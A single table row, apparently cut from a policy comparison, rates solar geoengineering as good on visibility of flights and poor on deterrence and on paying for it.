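| Solar geoengineering | **Good.** A programme large enough to cool the planet needs thousands of visible flights. | **Poor.** A desperate state may accept sanctions, and a sudden stop could bring the warming back. | **Poor.** Officials could measure the tonnes sprayed, but the payer would be a government, and paying might look like permission. |
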